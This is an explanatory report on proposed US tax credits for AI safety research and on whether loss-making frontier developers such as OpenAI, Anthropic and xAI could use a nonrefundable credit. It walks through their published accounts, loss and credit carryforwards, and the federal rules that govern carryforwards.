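# Nonrefundable tax credits and loss-making frontier AI developers

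## How a tax credit works and what has been proposed for AI safety

A tax credit is an amount that a taxpayer subtracts from the tax it owes. Governments use credits to subsidise activities they want more of, and the US federal government has used one to subsidise business research since 1981, with some gaps. Most credits are nonrefundable, which means they can reduce a company's tax to zero or to a legal minimum, but the government does not pay out any remainder. A company that owes no tax therefore gets no immediate benefit from them.

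This feature of tax law matters for AI safety research, which is work to make AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse. An advocacy group and a pair of law professors have each proposed a federal tax credit for it (a "safety credit"). Frontier developers, the companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that build the most capable general-purpose models, would have to do much of this research, and several of them have run large losses. How a safety credit would affect them depends heavily on details that the proposals mostly leave open.

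### Credits, deductions and the part a company cannot use

A tax credit reduces tax directly, whatever the taxpayer's rate, while a deduction reduces taxable income and is worth more to a taxpayer with a higher rate (Tax Policy Center, *What are tax credits and how do they differ from tax deductions?*). The federal rate for US corporations is a flat 21%, so a dollar of deduction saves 21 cents and a dollar of credit saves a dollar.

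The other terms describe what happens when a credit is larger than the tax owed. The cases below use a company with $100 million of taxable income, which owes $21 million in tax. They ignore the annual cap that stops US business credits from cancelling all of a large tax bill.

| Term | Meaning | The company's case |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | An amount subtracted from tax owed | A $10 million credit cuts the tax to $11 million and saves $10 million |
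| Deduction | An amount subtracted from taxable income | A $10 million deduction cuts the tax to $18.9 million and saves $2.1 million |
| Nonrefundable credit | A credit that never turns into cash from the government | A $30 million credit cancels the $21 million of tax and leaves $9 million unused |
| Refundable credit | A credit whose unused part the government pays to the claimant | The same credit cancels the tax and brings a payment of $9 million |
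| Transferable credit | A credit the claimant may sell to another taxpayer | The company sells the spare $9 million at, say, 90 cents on the dollar and receives $8.1 million |
| Carryforward | An unused credit or loss kept for later years | Next year the company owes $15 million, uses the $9 million and pays $6 million |

General descriptions of the tax system, such as the Tax Policy Center's *What is the difference between refundable and nonrefundable tax credits?*, treat any part of a nonrefundable credit that exceeds the tax owed as lost. Most business credits, however, belong to a group of 41 known as the general business credit, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *The General Business Credit* (2026), a company may generally carry an unused amount back one year and forward 20. Congress has written special rules to make some credits refundable or saleable, chiefly the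 clean-energy credits of the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. A safety credit added to the group of 41 without such rules would be nonrefundable.

### The research credit as a model

The largest of the 41 credits for corporations, measured by lost revenue, is the credit for increasing research activities in section 41 of the Internal Revenue Code. It is the obvious template for a safety credit, since it already has a definition of research, a body of regulations and an enforcement practice at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) reports that Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation expects the credit to cost $188.9 billion over fiscal years 2025 to 2029.

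Companies choose between two versions of the credit. The regular credit is 20% of research spending above a base amount, which depends on the company's receipts and its past ratio of research to receipts. The base must be at least half of current research spending, and since this minimum applies to nearly every company, the credit usually equals 10% of all research spending. The simplified version is 14% of research spending above half of the average for the previous three years. A dollar spent this year raises that average in each of the next three years, which lowers the effective rate to about 8%. The Congressional Research Service puts the average effective rate across both versions at 8.2%.

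Congress included the base amounts so that the credit would pay only for research that companies would not otherwise have done. The Congressional Research Service concludes that this has failed, and that a flat credit of about 8.2% on all qualifying spending would cost about the same and give the same incentive. It adds that companies with net losses cannot use the current credit, apart from a small concession for start-ups.

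An AI safety credit that used the section 41 definitions unchanged would leave out a good deal of safety work. Section 41 covers researchers' wages, supplies and leased computer time, but excludes buildings, most equipment and overheads. Only 65% of payments to outside contractors generally counts, which would reduce the credit for a developer that hires independent evaluators. Section 41 also excludes research in the social sciences, which would probably rule out much work on AI governance, and research on a product after its commercial production has begun, which could rule out safety testing of a model already on sale.

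Section 41 also restricts claims for rented computers. A company may claim for them only if, among other conditions, it is not their "primary user", a rule meant to stop companies from renting their own machines back to themselves. AI developers often reserve whole blocks of capacity in someone else's data centre, which could make them the primary user. In June 2026 OpenAI asked the Treasury to modernise the rule. The tax lawyer Andrew Leahey supported the request in Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026), arguing that exclusive use of a machine is not the same as owning it. Unless the Treasury changes the rule or Congress writes a different one, a safety credit modelled on section 41 could exclude one of the larger costs of safety experiments.

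### The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation

The most specific plan for a safety credit comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a technology advocacy group. In March 2025, Axios reported that ARI was about to urge Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget reconciliation package. Axios judged that financial incentives were more likely to succeed than regulation, in which Republicans had almost no interest.

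ARI set out the plan in a two-page memo, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*. A developer would receive a credit of 25% for "qualifying investments" in eight areas: AI governance, security, safety, bias and fairness, alignment (getting systems to act in line with human values), transparency, data privacy, and collaboration between people and AI. To claim it, the developer would have to

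- spend more on this research than it did in the previous year;
- publish its findings, with redactions where security calls for them;
- maintain a public Responsible Scaling Policy, a document on how it assesses the risks of its models and what safeguards it applies.

The Treasury and the IRS would administer the credit, with advice from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

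ARI argues for paying developers because safety research has what economists call a positive externality. The research benefits the public, but the developer who pays for it captures only part of the benefit and so does too little. ARI's main example is OpenAI, which in 2023 promised 20% of its computing power to a new "superalignment" team for research on severe risks and disbanded the team less than a year later.

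The memo does not discuss developers that owe no tax. In a one-sentence footnote to *AI Security Tax Incentives*, a longer explainer, ARI's Iskandar Haykel writes that the credit could be configured for developers operating at a loss, "for example, as refundable, transferable, or tradeable." Haykel does not choose among these, estimate what any of them would cost, or explain how a tradeable credit would differ from a transferable one. For the companies ARI has most in mind, this choice matters more than the 25% rate, because it determines whether a loss-making developer gets the credit's face value in cash, sells the credit at a discount, or waits until it owes tax.

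### The Matrix example

The explainer also gives a worked example that does not match the credit it is meant to illustrate. Haykel imagines a developer called Matrix with $1 billion of pre-tax income and $40 million of qualifying investments. Applying a 25% rate to the investments gives $10 million, as it would for an ordinary credit, but Haykel then treats the $10 million as a "tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income.

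Exempting income from tax has the same effect as deducting it. Without any incentive, Matrix would owe 21% of $1 billion, or $210 million. With a $10 million credit, it would owe $200 million. With $10 million of exempt income, it would owe 21% of $990 million, or $207.9 million, a saving of $2.1 million. The exemption subsidizes each dollar of safety research by 5.25 cents, compared with 25 cents for the credit.

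ARI probably did not intend this. The phrase "25 percent tax credit" appears in both the memo and the body of the explainer, where exempt income is only one example of how the credit might reduce tax. But a legislative drafter who worked from the Matrix case would produce an incentive about a fifth as strong as the stated credit. Matrix also has a billion dollars of income, so the example does not cover the difficulty in the footnote, which arises when a developer has no taxable income to exempt.

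### Total spending or the increase

Both ARI texts are also unclear about which spending earns the 25% credit. A developer must spend more than it did the previous year, but the credit could then apply to all of its spending or only to the increase. The Matrix example applies the rate to the full $40 million, which suggests the first reading. But Haykel defends the condition as a way to reward new investment "rather than subsidizing existing investments", and a credit on all spending would also subsidize the part that only matches the previous year's level.

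The two readings create very different incentives. Under a gate, a developer that spent $399 million last year earns a $100 million credit if it spends $400 million this year, but nothing if it spends $398 million. To keep qualifying, it must spend more each year. A developer that runs expensive experiments one year and spends slightly less the next loses the whole credit for the second year, so it has a reason to spread out its spending or relabel other work as safety research.

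A credit on the increase in spending has no such cliff, but it is much weaker than it looks. Suppose a developer spends an extra $1 million this year and then returns to its earlier plan. It earns an additional $250,000 now, but next year's base is $1 million higher, so if spending is still above that base, next year's credit is $250,000 lower. The developer has gained only the use of $250,000 for a year, which is worth about $23,000 at a discount rate of 10%, or 2.3% of the extra spending. If the increase is permanent, the developer earns the $250,000 once but spends an extra $1 million every year, so the subsidy is again 2.3% in present value.

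The original research credit of 1981 also had a rate of 25%, which applied to spending above the average of the previous three years or half of current spending, whichever was greater. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics pointed out that each increase in research spending raised the base by a third of that increase in each of the next three years. Congress dropped the moving average from the regular credit in 1989. If the base were a developer's spending in the previous year alone, each increase would raise the next year's base by its full amount.

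### Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's credit

The academic version of the idea comes from *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 *SMU Law Review* article by law professors Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel. They start from the claim that AI labs invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. They argue that rules forcing labs to bear the risks would fail politically, because policymakers see such rules as a handicap on US firms alone. A tax incentive avoids that objection because it can make safety research profitable without making other research unprofitable.

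Eyal and Arbel's framework has three parts: a credit for AI safety research, incentives for consumers who buy secure AI products, and the recapture of tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work. A 2025 draft, whose abstract appears in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*, also included escalating tax penalties as a separate mechanism. Doron Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron who reviewed the draft, lists the spending it would reward: alignment research, testing against adversarial attacks, interpretability (the study of how a model reaches its outputs) and training staff in secure design. Eyal and Arbel preferred to start with broad categories that an auditor could verify and refine them later.

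Narotzki's review mentions research credits, faster deduction of safety investments and direct subsidies as ways to deliver the money. If a developer has no taxable income, a faster deduction only increases its loss and an ordinary credit goes unused until it owes tax, while a direct subsidy arrives as cash. Recapture also works differently for an unused credit, because the government cannot take back a benefit the developer has not yet received, though it could cancel the credit.

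Neither the abstract of *Racing to Safety* nor Narotzki mentions companies without tax liability. Arbel's later account of the credit for a general audience, *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), shows why the matter might seem secondary. The safety credit is modeled on the tax credit for orphan drugs, medicines for rare diseases that the market had neglected. Arbel argues that the orphan drug credit "did not solve a financing problem", since drug companies had plenty of money. Instead, it changed where they put the next dollar, and a safety credit should do the same when a research director decides who gets the next team of engineers or cluster of chips. As evidence that money is not the obstacle, Arbel again cites OpenAI, whose safety team, by Arbel's figures, got 1% to 2% of computing power instead of the promised 20%.

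The argument is reasonable for labs with ample funds, but it leaves out the difference between having money and owing tax. A large drug company usually has both cash and a tax bill, so the orphan drug credit, a nonrefundable part of the general business credit, lowers the cost of a project in the year the company chooses it. An AI developer can hold billions of dollars from investors and owe no tax. Its research director would be weighing a cluster of chips today against a tax saving at some unknown later date. The more the company discounts that saving, the weaker the push toward safety that Arbel describes would be.

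### The loss problem elsewhere, and the state of legislation

In a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk, Daniel Polak states the problem more directly than the formal proposals do. He observes that most AI labs are making losses and could not benefit from a tax incentive without "some special feature", and suggests either a refundable credit or a right to claim the relief once the company turns a taxable profit. US business credits already provide the second option through carryforwards. Polak's main example, in the post also published on the forum LessWrong as *Tax incentives for AI safety*, is an extra deduction of half a safety researcher's salary. At the US corporate tax rate, this would be worth 10.5 cents per dollar of salary to a company with enough taxable income, but initially nothing to a company without any.

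The 2025 reconciliation law did not include ARI's credit, but it did restore the immediate deduction of research costs, which helps all research, including safety research. No bill to create a federal safety credit has come to light since, although a minor tax provision could easily escape notice. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. Regulation dominates the debate, and the bills described in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cover subjects ranging from copyright to kill switches.

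Tax proposals in this discussion more often charge AI companies than subsidize them. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) examines a range of tax instruments for feasibility, measurement problems and effects on innovation, and concludes that each must fit the particular harm it addresses. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced an American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would tax the equity of large AI companies and give the public a stake in them. Unlike an income tax, a tax on equity can reach a company that has never made a profit. The bill is based on a plan explained by its originators in the LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*.

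### A $400 million example

A developer that spends $400 million in a year on qualifying safety research would earn a $100 million credit if ARI's rate applied to all of that spending. These amounts are ten times those of Matrix and do not describe any actual company. The table shows what the same spending would yield under each reading of the ARI texts, assuming the developer owed enough tax to use the incentive immediately and had spent $300 million the year before.

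| Reading of the proposal | Matrix ($40 million, after $30 million) | Developer ($400 million, after $300 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% credit on total spending | $10 million | $100 million |
| 25% credit on the increase | $2.5 million | $25 million |
| Exempt income equal to 25% of total spending | $2.1 million | $21 million |
| Exempt income equal to 25% of the increase | $0.53 million | $5.25 million |

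The first row is the most generous reading and the simplest to work with. The developer must still spend more than it did the year before to qualify, but the size of the credit then depends only on this year's spending. The row also leaves out a rule for the existing research credit that requires a company to reduce its research deductions by the amount of the credit. If Congress copied that rule, a taxpaying developer that received the $100 million credit would pay $21 million more in tax because of the lost deductions, leaving it $79 million better off.

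Credit designs can be compared by their effective credit rate, which is the present value of the credit a company expects to receive divided by the spending that earned it. In this example, the rate is the full 25% for a developer that already owes enough tax to use the whole credit. If the credit is nonrefundable, the rate is zero for a developer that never owes tax and somewhere in between for one that expects to owe tax eventually. The first step in estimating the rate is therefore to establish how much tax the company owes.

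## Checking whether a developer has tax to offset

No outsider can look up the federal tax that a developer owes. Tax returns are confidential, and the profits and losses that companies publish follow accounting rules, which differ from tax rules on several of the items that matter most to AI developers. A company can report a loss of tens of billions of dollars that never reaches its tax return, while one with healthy published profits can owe nothing. The accounts still allow a rough estimate, in five steps:

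1. Take the profit or loss before income tax of the US companies that file a return together.
2. Remove gains and losses that tax law ignores, such as changes in the estimated value of convertible notes.
3. Replace accounting expenses with the deductions that tax law allows for the same items, chiefly stock pay, research and equipment.
4. If the result is negative, the company has a net operating loss, which it carries forward. If it is positive, subtract losses carried forward from earlier years.
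5. Apply the 21% rate, subtract the credits the company already uses, and check whether a separate minimum tax applies.

A safety credit can offset only the tax that remains, within the annual cap on business credits. For step 4, Wamhoff and Gardner (2026) explain in *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes* that losses made since 2018 never expire but can cancel at most 80% of a year's taxable income. A newly profitable developer therefore owes some tax even if its past losses far exceed its current income.

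Choosing the starting figure takes care because companies publish several measures of their losses. "Adjusted" losses usually leave out stock pay. A net loss "attributable" to a company leaves out the share that belongs to other owners of its subsidiaries.

### Where accounts and tax returns differ

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares, and AI developers have raised a lot of money this way. When a developer's value rises, the shares it will owe the lender become more valuable too. If it carries the notes at their current value, it must record the increase as a loss in its published accounts, even though it has paid nothing. Tax law generally ignores this loss. It also gives the developer no deduction for the rise in its share price when the notes convert, so the loss never becomes a carryforward.

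Stock pay is deductible, but at a different time from the expense in the accounts and often for a different amount. In its accounts, a developer spreads an award's value on the grant date over the years in which the employee earns it. For ordinary share units, the tax deduction comes when the shares vest and equals their value then. If a developer grants an engineer units worth $50,000 and they are worth $200,000 when they vest, it records a total expense of $50,000 but deducts $200,000 on its tax return. Private companies often add a condition that units vest only when the company goes public or is sold, so a stock market listing can trigger several years of deductions at once.

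From 2022 to 2024, companies had to spread domestic research costs over five years, starting from the middle of the first year, so they could deduct only 10% of the cost in the year they spent the money. The 2025 tax law restored the immediate deduction for domestic research and let companies deduct the costs they had not yet deducted from those earlier years. Accountants also treat research as an immediate expense, so the accounts and the tax return now roughly match, apart from these catch-up deductions. However, companies must still spread foreign research costs over 15 years, and they may choose to spread domestic costs.

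Equipment creates a gap between accounting income and taxable income for developers that own their chips. The 2025 law permanently restored the right to deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year a company starts using it, whereas the accounts spread the cost over the equipment's useful life. If a developer buys $1 billion of servers and expects them to last five years, it records an expense of $200 million in the first year but deducts all $1 billion. The gap reverses over the next four years, when the developer still records an expense but has nothing left to deduct. A developer that keeps buying more servers each year can put off the reversal for a long time. Developers that rent computing power mostly deduct the rent as they use it, so this adjustment matters less to them.

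These differences save established companies a lot of tax. Wamhoff and Gardner of the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a research group critical of corporate tax breaks, added up the 2025 disclosures of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla. They found that the four companies saved $15.3 billion in tax from fast depreciation, $13.8 billion from the catch-up on research costs and $9.7 billion from stock options. At a 21% rate, the depreciation saving alone corresponds to about $73 billion of deductions.

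### OpenAI

In *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, the technology writer Ed Zitron published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified. In 2025 the company had revenue of $13.07 billion and spent $19.18 billion on research. Its operating loss, which includes all running costs but excludes interest and revaluations, was $20.92 billion. Its net loss was $60.35 billion, of which $38.53 billion was attributable to OpenAI itself.

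None of these figures is OpenAI's taxable loss. The table starts from the largest and goes as far as the published numbers allow.

| Step | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Net loss, including the part that belongs to other owners | −60.35 |
| Add back the loss from revaluing convertible interests and warrants | +41.55 |
| Loss after removing revaluations | −18.80 |
| Replace the accounting cost of stock pay with its value at vesting | Unknown |
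| Replace accounting depreciation with tax depreciation | Unknown, but probably a larger loss |
| Deduct research costs left over from 2022 to 2024 | Up to about −7.0 for 2024 spending alone |

The last row is based on OpenAI's $7.81 billion of research spending in 2024. Under the old rules, 90% of that would have remained undeducted at the end of the year. The row assumes that all the spending was domestic and that OpenAI took the full catch-up deduction in 2025.

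The unknown rows make the size of OpenAI's 2025 taxable loss uncertain, but there is little doubt that it had one. To owe tax for that year, OpenAI would have needed adjustments that added more than $18.8 billion to its income, and only the treatment of research spending is on that scale. Under the rules of 2022 to 2024, OpenAI could have deducted about $1.9 billion of its 2025 research spending in the first year instead of $19.18 billion. Its loss would then have shrunk from $18.8 billion to about $1.5 billion, and a modest adjustment for stock pay could have given it taxable income. A change in one deduction rule can therefore determine whether a company with an operating loss of $21 billion has any tax for a credit to offset.

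It is less clear how much of the loss OpenAI can carry forward. Before it converted to a for-profit corporation in 2025, the business had outside "members", the usual term for owners of a limited liability company, and its accounts assign $17.87 billion of the 2025 net loss to them. Tax law treats most such companies as partnerships, whose losses pass to the owners, so some of the pre-conversion losses may belong to investors.

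The losses have since grown. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's operating loss reached $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $10.1 billion in the second, even though revenue rose by around half. These adjusted figures exclude stock pay, which came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it brings the quarter's operating loss to about $13.5 billion on revenue of $10 billion. For tax purposes, the amount to include is the value of the stock that vested in the quarter, which could be far from $2.6 billion. But even with no stock deduction, the loss would exceed $10 billion, so OpenAI would not be close to owing tax.

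### Anthropic

Anthropic has published larger net losses than OpenAI, but its business is much closer to profit. Its prospectus showed revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the loss to the revaluation of notes as Anthropic's share price rose, and puts the company's cash flow for the same six months at positive $3.9 billion. Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter, according to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*.

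Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the $974 million profit was followed by a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. Anthropic's net loss that quarter was $23.3 billion, again mostly from the notes. The company blames the operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, and also cites a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' charitable donations.

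For a company this close to zero, the adjustments decide whether there is taxable income at all. Leaving out stock pay and the donation charge, Anthropic's operating margin for the quarter was 15%, or about $2.6 billion. This implies a stock pay expense of roughly $1.1 billion. Both items look different on a tax return:

- A corporation can deduct charitable gifts only up to 10% of its taxable income, so a $2 billion charge may produce a much smaller deduction in the same year.
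- The stock deduction depends on how many shares vest and at what price. Anthropic has applied to list its shares on Nasdaq. If its employees' units vest only on a listing, the deduction in that year could exceed the whole year's profit.

Taxable income for the quarter, before any carryforwards, could therefore range from more than $2 billion to a substantial loss. Tax is also calculated annually, so the second-quarter profit and third-quarter loss will be combined with results from the rest of 2026. In later years, equipment may matter more. Nolan describes an Anthropic plan to replace short-term contracts with its own dedicated infrastructure. Anthropic could immediately deduct the cost of any equipment it owns, and so keep reporting taxable losses after its accounts show a profit.

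Anthropic had never made an operating profit before the second quarter of 2026, so it should have losses from earlier years to carry forward, and probably unused research credits too. Judging a safety credit requires knowing the size of these carryforwards and how much of them the company expects to use. Companies disclose both in the income-tax note to their audited accounts. The headline results cannot show whether Anthropic would use a 2026 credit in 2027 or some years later.

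Anthropic's legal form doesn't affect whether it has tax to offset. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. A public benefit corporation is subject to corporate income tax like any other corporation.

### xAI inside SpaceX

Elon Musk's AI developer xAI merged with the social network X, and the rocket company SpaceX then acquired the combined business, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Whether a tax credit helps xAI therefore depends on whether SpaceX owes tax.

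US law lets a parent company file a single tax return with the domestic subsidiaries in which it owns at least 80% of the votes and value. One member's loss then offsets another member's profit in the same year. Losses from before a company joined the group are harder to use against the other members' income, and a large change in a company's ownership limits how much of its old losses and credits it can use each year.

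According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its connectivity business, mainly the Starlink satellite network, had an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025. The AI business lost $6.4 billion and the space business lost $0.7 billion, for a total operating loss of $2.6 billion. These are accounting figures, and SpaceX and xAI filed separate tax returns for 2025 because SpaceX didn't buy xAI until early 2026. But if the same pattern continues in a joint return, AI losses will cancel the taxable profit from Starlink. The group would then use xAI's losses sooner, but this would also eliminate the tax that a credit could have offset.

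The filing contains some evidence of this effect. At the end of 2024, management expected SpaceX on its own to use $659 million of research credits in 2025. But the combined accounts for 2025 include a deferred federal tax cost of exactly $659 million, and unused credits rose during the year. SpaceX apparently wrote the credits down instead of using them. It attributes its write-downs to the combined group's accumulated losses, although the larger deductions available under the 2025 law may also have contributed.

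SpaceX's tax note is a good example of what to look for. The main federal figures for the end of 2025, with the group-wide write-down, were as follows.

| Item | Amount | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Loss carryforwards | $9,728 million | Future income that SpaceX can shelter, worth at most $2,043 million of tax at 21% |
| Credit carryforwards | $3,586 million | Future tax that SpaceX can cancel dollar for dollar, with the first credits expiring in 2036 |
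| Valuation allowance (all jurisdictions) | $8,286 million | Write-down of tax assets that SpaceX will probably not be able to use |
| Current tax expense for 2025 | −$11 million | The accounts' estimate of tax on the year's income, here a small benefit |
| Tax paid in cash in 2025, net of refunds | $70 million | Payments during the year, which can relate to other years |

The group's unused credits are worth more than its unused losses, and it would have to use them before a new safety credit. The valuation allowance, which covers nearly all of SpaceX's net US tax assets, is an accounting judgement that SpaceX is more likely than not to get no benefit from those assets. SpaceX keeps them and could still use them if its profits recover. The allowance excludes some state items and "transferrable investment tax credits", which SpaceX expects to be worth something. SpaceX wrote down its ordinary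 research credits but not the credits it could sell, which matters for the design of a safety credit.

The note's figures also imply that the combined companies' tax loss in 2025 exceeded their accounting loss. At the end of 2024, all their loss carryforwards had a tax value of $572 million, equivalent to at most $2.7 billion of federal losses at the 21% rate. A year later, federal loss carryforwards were $9.7 billion. The companies therefore added at least about $7 billion of federal tax losses in 2025, while their US accounting loss was $4.0 billion. Fast depreciation probably explains much of the gap. The AI business alone spent $12.7 billion on data centres and other capital investment that year, and deferred tax from deducting equipment faster for tax purposes than in the accounts rose from $2.4 billion to $5.2 billion.

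SpaceX's operations brought in $6.8 billion in cash in 2025 and another $1.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026). A legislator who judged the company's tax position from its cash flow would have expected a sizable tax bill.

### Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon

Frontier developers inside highly profitable groups are much better placed to use a credit. Alphabet, for example, can use credits for Google's AI research against tax on its advertising profits. But if the safety credit followed section 41, it would cover only research done in the United States, which would exclude work at Google DeepMind's London headquarters.

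These groups have also cut their tax bills sharply. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla reported $315 billion of US profits for 2025 and paid 4.9% of it in federal income tax, according to Gardner (2026), in *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes*. That is about $15.4 billion, and the companies' shares were very uneven:

- Meta reported a current federal tax expense of $2.8 billion on $79 billion of profits, or 3.5%, according to ITEP.
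- Amazon's federal bill fell from $9 billion in 2024 to $1.2 billion in 2025. The figures come from a letter by Senator Elizabeth Warren, which Thomson Reuters' *Experts find profitable corporations paid little or no federal income tax* describes.
- Tesla owed nothing.
- Subtracting these from the total leaves roughly $11 billion for Alphabet. Its own tax note, *Income Taxes*, says that its 2025 results reflect the new law's faster deductions for research and equipment.

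The Meta figure is an estimate of its tax bill for the year, which may differ from the cash it paid that year, as SpaceX's accounts show. Gardner's comparison of four companies did not include Microsoft, but ITEP lists it among six corporations that together received 42% of the tax subsidies ITEP counted. Only a company with large profits can benefit from tax breaks on that scale.

A $100 million safety credit would equal about 8% of Amazon's 2025 tax bill and less than 1% of Alphabet's. These bills are net of the credits the companies already used, including $8.8 billion of research credits across the four companies that Wamhoff and Gardner studied. A group that has already reached the annual cap on business credits will have to carry a new credit forward even though it still pays tax.

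Large published profits do not guarantee a tax bill either. By October 2026, ITEP had counted 114 profitable corporations that paid no federal income tax for 2025, including Tesla and the software company Palantir. ITEP found that at least 40 of a sample of 88 such companies had used the research credit to cut their tax substantially. A nonrefundable safety credit would have given these companies nothing for 2025, just as it would give nothing to a company with heavy losses.

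The corporate minimum tax limits how much the largest companies can reduce their tax. It applies to corporations whose published profits average more than $1 billion a year over three years, and is 15% of those profits after several adjustments, including one that preserves fast depreciation. Meta expected the 2025 law to cut its federal cash taxes significantly, but the minimum tax blocked about $16 billion of the benefit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Meta Tax Giveaway $16 Billion Less Thanks to Biden-Era Law*. Wamhoff and Gardner report that the Treasury has since proposed a rule that could restore most of it. Business credits can also reduce the minimum tax, so a company that owes it has tax that a safety credit could offset. The minimum tax doesn't apply to developers with years of published losses.

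AI developers cannot use their credits against the tax their big investors owe. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI, but each stake is well below the 80% needed to file a consolidated tax return. If Google and Anthropic ran the same safety experiment, Google could use its credit to reduce its next tax payment, while Anthropic might have to wait years to use its own.

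### New laboratories and nonprofit evaluators

A laboratory that has raised money but sells nothing may still have taxable income from interest. If it holds $2 billion of investors' money at 4% interest, it earns $80 million a year, and if it spends only $50 million, it has $30 million of taxable income and owes $6.3 million before credits. Most such laboratories spend far more than they earn in interest, so they accumulate unused losses and credits. New funding rounds can make these harder to use, because a large enough change in ownership triggers limits on them. Many young laboratories also close or are sold before they make a profit. Some can use the research credit against payroll tax under its concession for start-ups.

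Nonprofit evaluators, such as METR, test developers' models for dangerous capabilities and study how AI agents behave. Such a charity pays no income tax on its main work, so it can't use a nonrefundable credit against that work now or in any later year. The credit could offset tax on income unrelated to its mission, but this would help only a little, and few evaluators have such income. If a developer hires the evaluator, the developer can claim a credit for part of the fee, but the value of that credit depends on the developer's own tax position. This doesn't apply to an evaluator funded by grants, since it has no such customer.

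A nonprofit owner does not make a company tax-exempt. A charitable foundation partly owns OpenAI, but the business itself is a taxable corporation and belongs with the other developers with heavy losses.

### Five types of claimant

The table sorts claimants by how much tax they have to offset. A company can change type quickly. Anthropic went from large operating losses to a profit and back to a small loss within a year, and buying xAI increased SpaceX's losses.

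| Claimant | Examples | Evidence to look for | First-year value of a nonrefundable credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable group | Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | A federal tax bill that remains after existing credits | Usually the full amount, unless the annual cap on credits already binds |
| Developer near break-even with loss carryforwards | Anthropic | Small operating profits or losses once revaluations are out, and the carryforwards in the tax note | Nothing or a part, with the rest likely to follow if profits last |
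| Heavy loss-maker | OpenAI, SpaceX with xAI | Large losses after removing revaluations, or a full valuation allowance | Nothing, possibly for many years |
| Pre-revenue startup | A new laboratory that lives on investors' money | No sales, and costs well above its interest income | Nothing, and perhaps nothing ever |
| Tax-exempt body | METR and other nonprofit evaluators | Charitable status and no taxable sideline | Nothing, in this or any later year |

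## Working out what a credit carried forward is worth

A credit that a developer cannot use this year may still save it tax later, if it makes enough taxable profit before the credit expires. The credit's value depends on how much tax the developer will owe, the amount of older losses and credits it must use first, and how long it has to wait. Federal rules set the order in which losses and credits are used, and they make the wait longer than a profit forecast alone would suggest.

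### From income to usable credit

A company deducts losses carried forward from its income before it applies credits to its tax. Under section 172 of the Internal Revenue Code (*Net operating loss deduction*), losses made since 2018 can cancel up to 80% of a later year's income and don't expire. Older losses can cancel all of a later year's income but expire after 20 years. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so it has only the newer kind.

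A company cannot save its losses and use its credits first. It would often prefer to, because credits expire and newer losses do not, but section 172 carries each loss to the earliest year with income and counts it as used to the extent of that income, whether or not the company gains much from it.

The company then works out its tax at 21% and applies its credits. Under section 38(c) of the Internal Revenue Code, a corporation's business credits cannot exceed its income tax minus 25% of the part of that tax above $25,000. That comes to 75% of the tax plus $6,250, so a large company can offset about 75% of its tax.

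The table follows a developer with $1 billion of income and at least $800 million of stored losses.

| Step | Calculation | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Income before stored losses | | 1,000 |
| Stored losses used | 80% of income | 800 |
| Taxable income | 1,000 − 800 | 200 |
| Tax before credits | 21% of 200 | 42 |
| Most credit it can use | 75% of 42 | 31.5 |
| Tax it still pays | 42 − 31.5 | 10.5 |

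While its stored losses last, the developer can use credits equal to 3.15% of its income each year. With $1 billion of income, it can use less than a third of a $100 million safety credit, and it would need about $3.2 billion to use the whole credit in one year. Once the losses run out, the share rises to 15.75%, and $635 million of income is enough.

Section 39 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Carryback and carryforward of unused credits*, covers credits that a company cannot use in the year it earns them. The company first applies an unused credit to the previous year's tax, if there is room under that year's limit, and then carries what is left forward for up to 20 years. The one-year carryback could help a developer near break-even that makes a profit one year and a loss the next. It would not help in the first year of a safety credit, because a company cannot carry a credit back to a year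 before the credit existed.

Repeal would not cancel credits that companies had already earned, according to the Congressional Research Service. The ten-year expiry date in ARI's plan would therefore stop developers from earning new credits, but they could still use those they had carried forward.

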